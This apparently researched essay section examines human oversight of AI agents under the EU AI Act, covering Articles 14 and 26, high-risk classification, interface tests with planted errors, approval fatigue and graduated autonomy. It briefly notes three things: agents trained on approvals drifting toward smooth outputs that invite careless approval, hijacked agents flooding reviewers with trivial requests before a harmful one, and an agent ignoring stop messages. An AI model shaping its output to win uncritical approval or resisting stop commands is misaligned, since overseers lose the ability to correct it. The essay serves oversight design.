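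Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd on camera, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

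Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

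Deployers can otherwise organise their staff as they like. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often cite an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has the skill to spot an error or the authority to refuse.

### Which agents the duties cover

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a machine, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. It can also be high-risk because it is intended for one of the specific uses the Act lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

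The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these categories. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they allow a rough sorting of agents.

| Agent's job | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match supplier invoices | No | Bookkeeping isn't a listed use |
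| Write and test software | No, if the provider consistently excludes listed uses | Software development isn't a listed use |
| Rank job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is listed |
| Score a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Credit scoring of people is listed |
| Assess a company's credit from its accounts | No | The listed use covers people, not companies |
| Do any office task, with no uses excluded | Yes, under the draft | Its advertised purpose includes listed uses |

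The last row could affect many products. If a provider presents an agent as useful for everything, the draft treats high-risk uses as part of its purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could bring chatbots and agentic systems under the rules. Most general coding assistants probably fall outside the rules, but their status depends partly on how their makers describe them.

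A customer can also change an agent's status by giving it a high-risk purpose. If the bookkeeper's employer told the invoice agent to rank job applicants, the firm could take on the provider's duties, including the duty to design an interface for effective oversight, even though it has no control over the agent's interface.

The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so an agent remains high-risk even when a person oversees it. A provider can claim an exemption if the system's task is narrow and procedural, or only preparatory, and the system doesn't profile people. But splitting a hiring decision among several agents, each with a small preparatory task, doesn't avoid the rules, because the draft's assessment covers the combined system.

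### Postponed dates and missing standards

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. If a provider follows an official "harmonised" standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still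 in development.

The Commission has also promised guidelines on how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. In November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Turning the requirements into tests

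Until the standards are available, providers have to decide for themselves how to show that an interface meets Article 14. The questions and tests below are suggestions, not official criteria.

| Requirement | Question about the interface | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits | Can overseers tell which jobs the agent does badly? | Their predictions of which test jobs the agent will get wrong |
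| Detect anomalies | Does the display reveal an agent that is busy doing the wrong thing? | Share of planted errors they catch, and share of correct work they reject |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Do they still disagree when the agent is wrong? | Their decisions on similar cases with and without the agent's recommendation |
| Interpret output | Do they know what will happen if they approve? | Their description of an action's effect, compared with the real effect |
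| Override or reverse | Can they refuse or undo one action without abandoning the job? | Share of overrides that take effect, and a list of actions nobody can undo |
| Stop safely | Does the stop control work from every device while the agent is busy? | Time from the command to the agent's last action, and the state of its files afterwards |

These tests should involve the people who will do the job, with their normal workload, because a screenshot of a stop button doesn't show whether they can use it.

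Article 14 sets no minimum score for such tests. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, everyone could have refused the dangerous command, but only 13.6% did. If a high-risk system used a similar prompt, the text of Article 14 would allow two readings. The provider could argue that the prompt enabled people to refuse, and a regulator could answer that people must also be able to oversee the system "effectively" and plainly weren't doing so.

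Article 14's only numerical requirement is that two people verify a biometric identification, and it sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch. If each reviewer independently caught 13.6% of errors, the two together would catch about 25%.

The requirement on automation bias is weaker still, because overseers need only remain aware of the tendency. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" might satisfy it, yet Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent the bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard this duty is to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can't control how many cases an hour the deployer's staff have to review.

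### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. An agency can then adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is officially in charge of it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

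The AI Act avoids part of this problem. Oversight under Article 14 deals especially with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, so it isn't meant to be the only protection. The Commission also holds that adding a person doesn't make a system low-risk, which prevents one use of oversight as an excuse. But a provider could still assign the remaining risk to an overseer without measuring how much of it the overseer catches. Green's demand for evidence would fill that gap.

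The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people get worse at supervising agents the more they do it, a problem it sums up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to agents get less practice at weighing evidence and doing the task themselves, both of which they need to judge the agent. Newcomers may never acquire those skills.

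Companies may also train agents on records of what users approved. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval more likely. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they treat approval as proof that the work was good.

The decline in skill is plausible, given Bainbridge's account of plant operators, but there is little evidence of it among people who use agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of chatbots and older automation, and on users' self-reports. Experience with agents made no detectable difference in *Looks Fine to Me*, but that study didn't follow people over time, so it can't rule out a gradual loss of skill.

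### Planted errors, review times, shifts and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. One of their remedies is to plant known errors in the agent's output and check whether the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer misses too many, the organisation can give them a break, different work or more training.

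Planting errors among the requests would show how often reviewers catch them, which is evidence that Article 14 doesn't require, but measuring one person's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, it runs from about 60% to 78%. At one planted error per 50 requests, planting 100 would take 5,000 requests, so a small organisation would have to pool results across its staff. The software must also prevent planted actions from running, even if the reviewer approves them.

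Organisations can also track how long people spend on reviews. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work is more complex, the reviewer may have stopped reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a request open while they do something else. Review times are therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as a target.

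Shifts, enforced breaks and task rotation address fatigue, which was the smaller part of the problem in Anthropic's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regularly practising the work without AI, which addresses the loss of skill.

Separating roles means the person who reviews an action shouldn't benefit from its approval. With most agents, the operator and the overseer are the same person, and that person wants the job finished. A bookkeeper who has to send a reconciliation today has a reason to press "approve". A colleague without that deadline would have less reason to approve it but would also know less about the job, and a very small firm may have nobody else to ask. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority but doesn't require them to be independent.

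Under the Act, a provider can make these remedies binding by specifying them as oversight measures in its instructions, which the deployer has to follow. If the instructions for a hiring agent required planted errors and a second reviewer, an employer that used neither would be in breach. But providers have little commercial reason to write such instructions, because following them makes the product more expensive to use.

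Mitchell and colleagues accept that better displays help, but point out that an explanation is useful only to someone with the knowledge and energy to question it.

### The case for an imperfect overseer

Human oversight can make it easier to hold someone accountable, even if the overseer misses most errors. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign overseers with real authority and keep logs, so investigators can find out who decided what. But holding an overseer accountable is unfair if they had no realistic chance of catching the error, and Green expects organisations to exploit this. Investigators can reduce that risk by also examining the organisation's choices, as the NTSB did when it criticised Uber's staffing and supervision as well as the operator.

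People affected by a decision also need someone who can change it. Deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) notes that Article 86 also gives them a right to a meaningful explanation. A rejected job applicant could use that explanation to challenge an agent's ranking, and the overseer could then reverse the ranking. Checking one disputed ranking is easier than scanning a thousand, because the reviewer has a reason for doubt and can hear the applicant's side. But the right to an explanation protects only people who suspect a mistake, and it can't undo harm such as the leak of a salary file.

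An overseer who notices one mistake can also prevent an agent from repeating it by suspending the whole system. Suppose an overseer has a 13.6% chance of noticing each wrongful rejection by a hiring agent. If the chances are independent, the overseer has a 52% chance of noticing at least one of the first five and a 77% chance of noticing at least one of the first ten. The real chances are probably lower, since whatever hid the first mistake may hide the next. Suspension also requires a stop command that works, and Yue's messages to OpenClaw did not. It comes too late when a single action does all the damage.

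These are good reasons to give a person the power to intervene, but they don't address Green's main objection, which is to organisations that count on that person to catch errors reliably.

### The Singapore Consensus on approval gates

The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including some from AI companies, governments and universities. Its companion report on agents says that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, and that approval of individual actions "is already showing strain".

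Some of the evidence comes from companies that sell agents. Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit the problem by wearing reviewers down or by showing them harmless-looking summaries. For instance, an attacker who hijacked an agent could make it send dozens of trivial requests before the harmful one.

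Bengio and colleagues recommend asking for human decisions only at selected points. They cite a Singapore government framework that requires approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and at limits set by the user. They also want people to be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions, using controls it can't tamper with. Article 14 would allow this approach because it ties oversight to risk and autonomy, not to a fixed number of approvals.

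They also support "graduated autonomy", which means relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This saves attention, but Endsley's automation conundrum suggests that people will be less ready to step in as the agent improves. Measuring reliability by approval rate can also mislead the organisation. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful, and the reviewer refuses 13.6% of harmful actions and no harmless ones. The reviewer will refuse about three actions, and the log will show a 99.7% approval rate. An organisation that relied on that rate would relax its checks even though the reviewer had approved about 17 harmful actions. Testing the reviewer with planted errors first would show how few harmful actions they catch.
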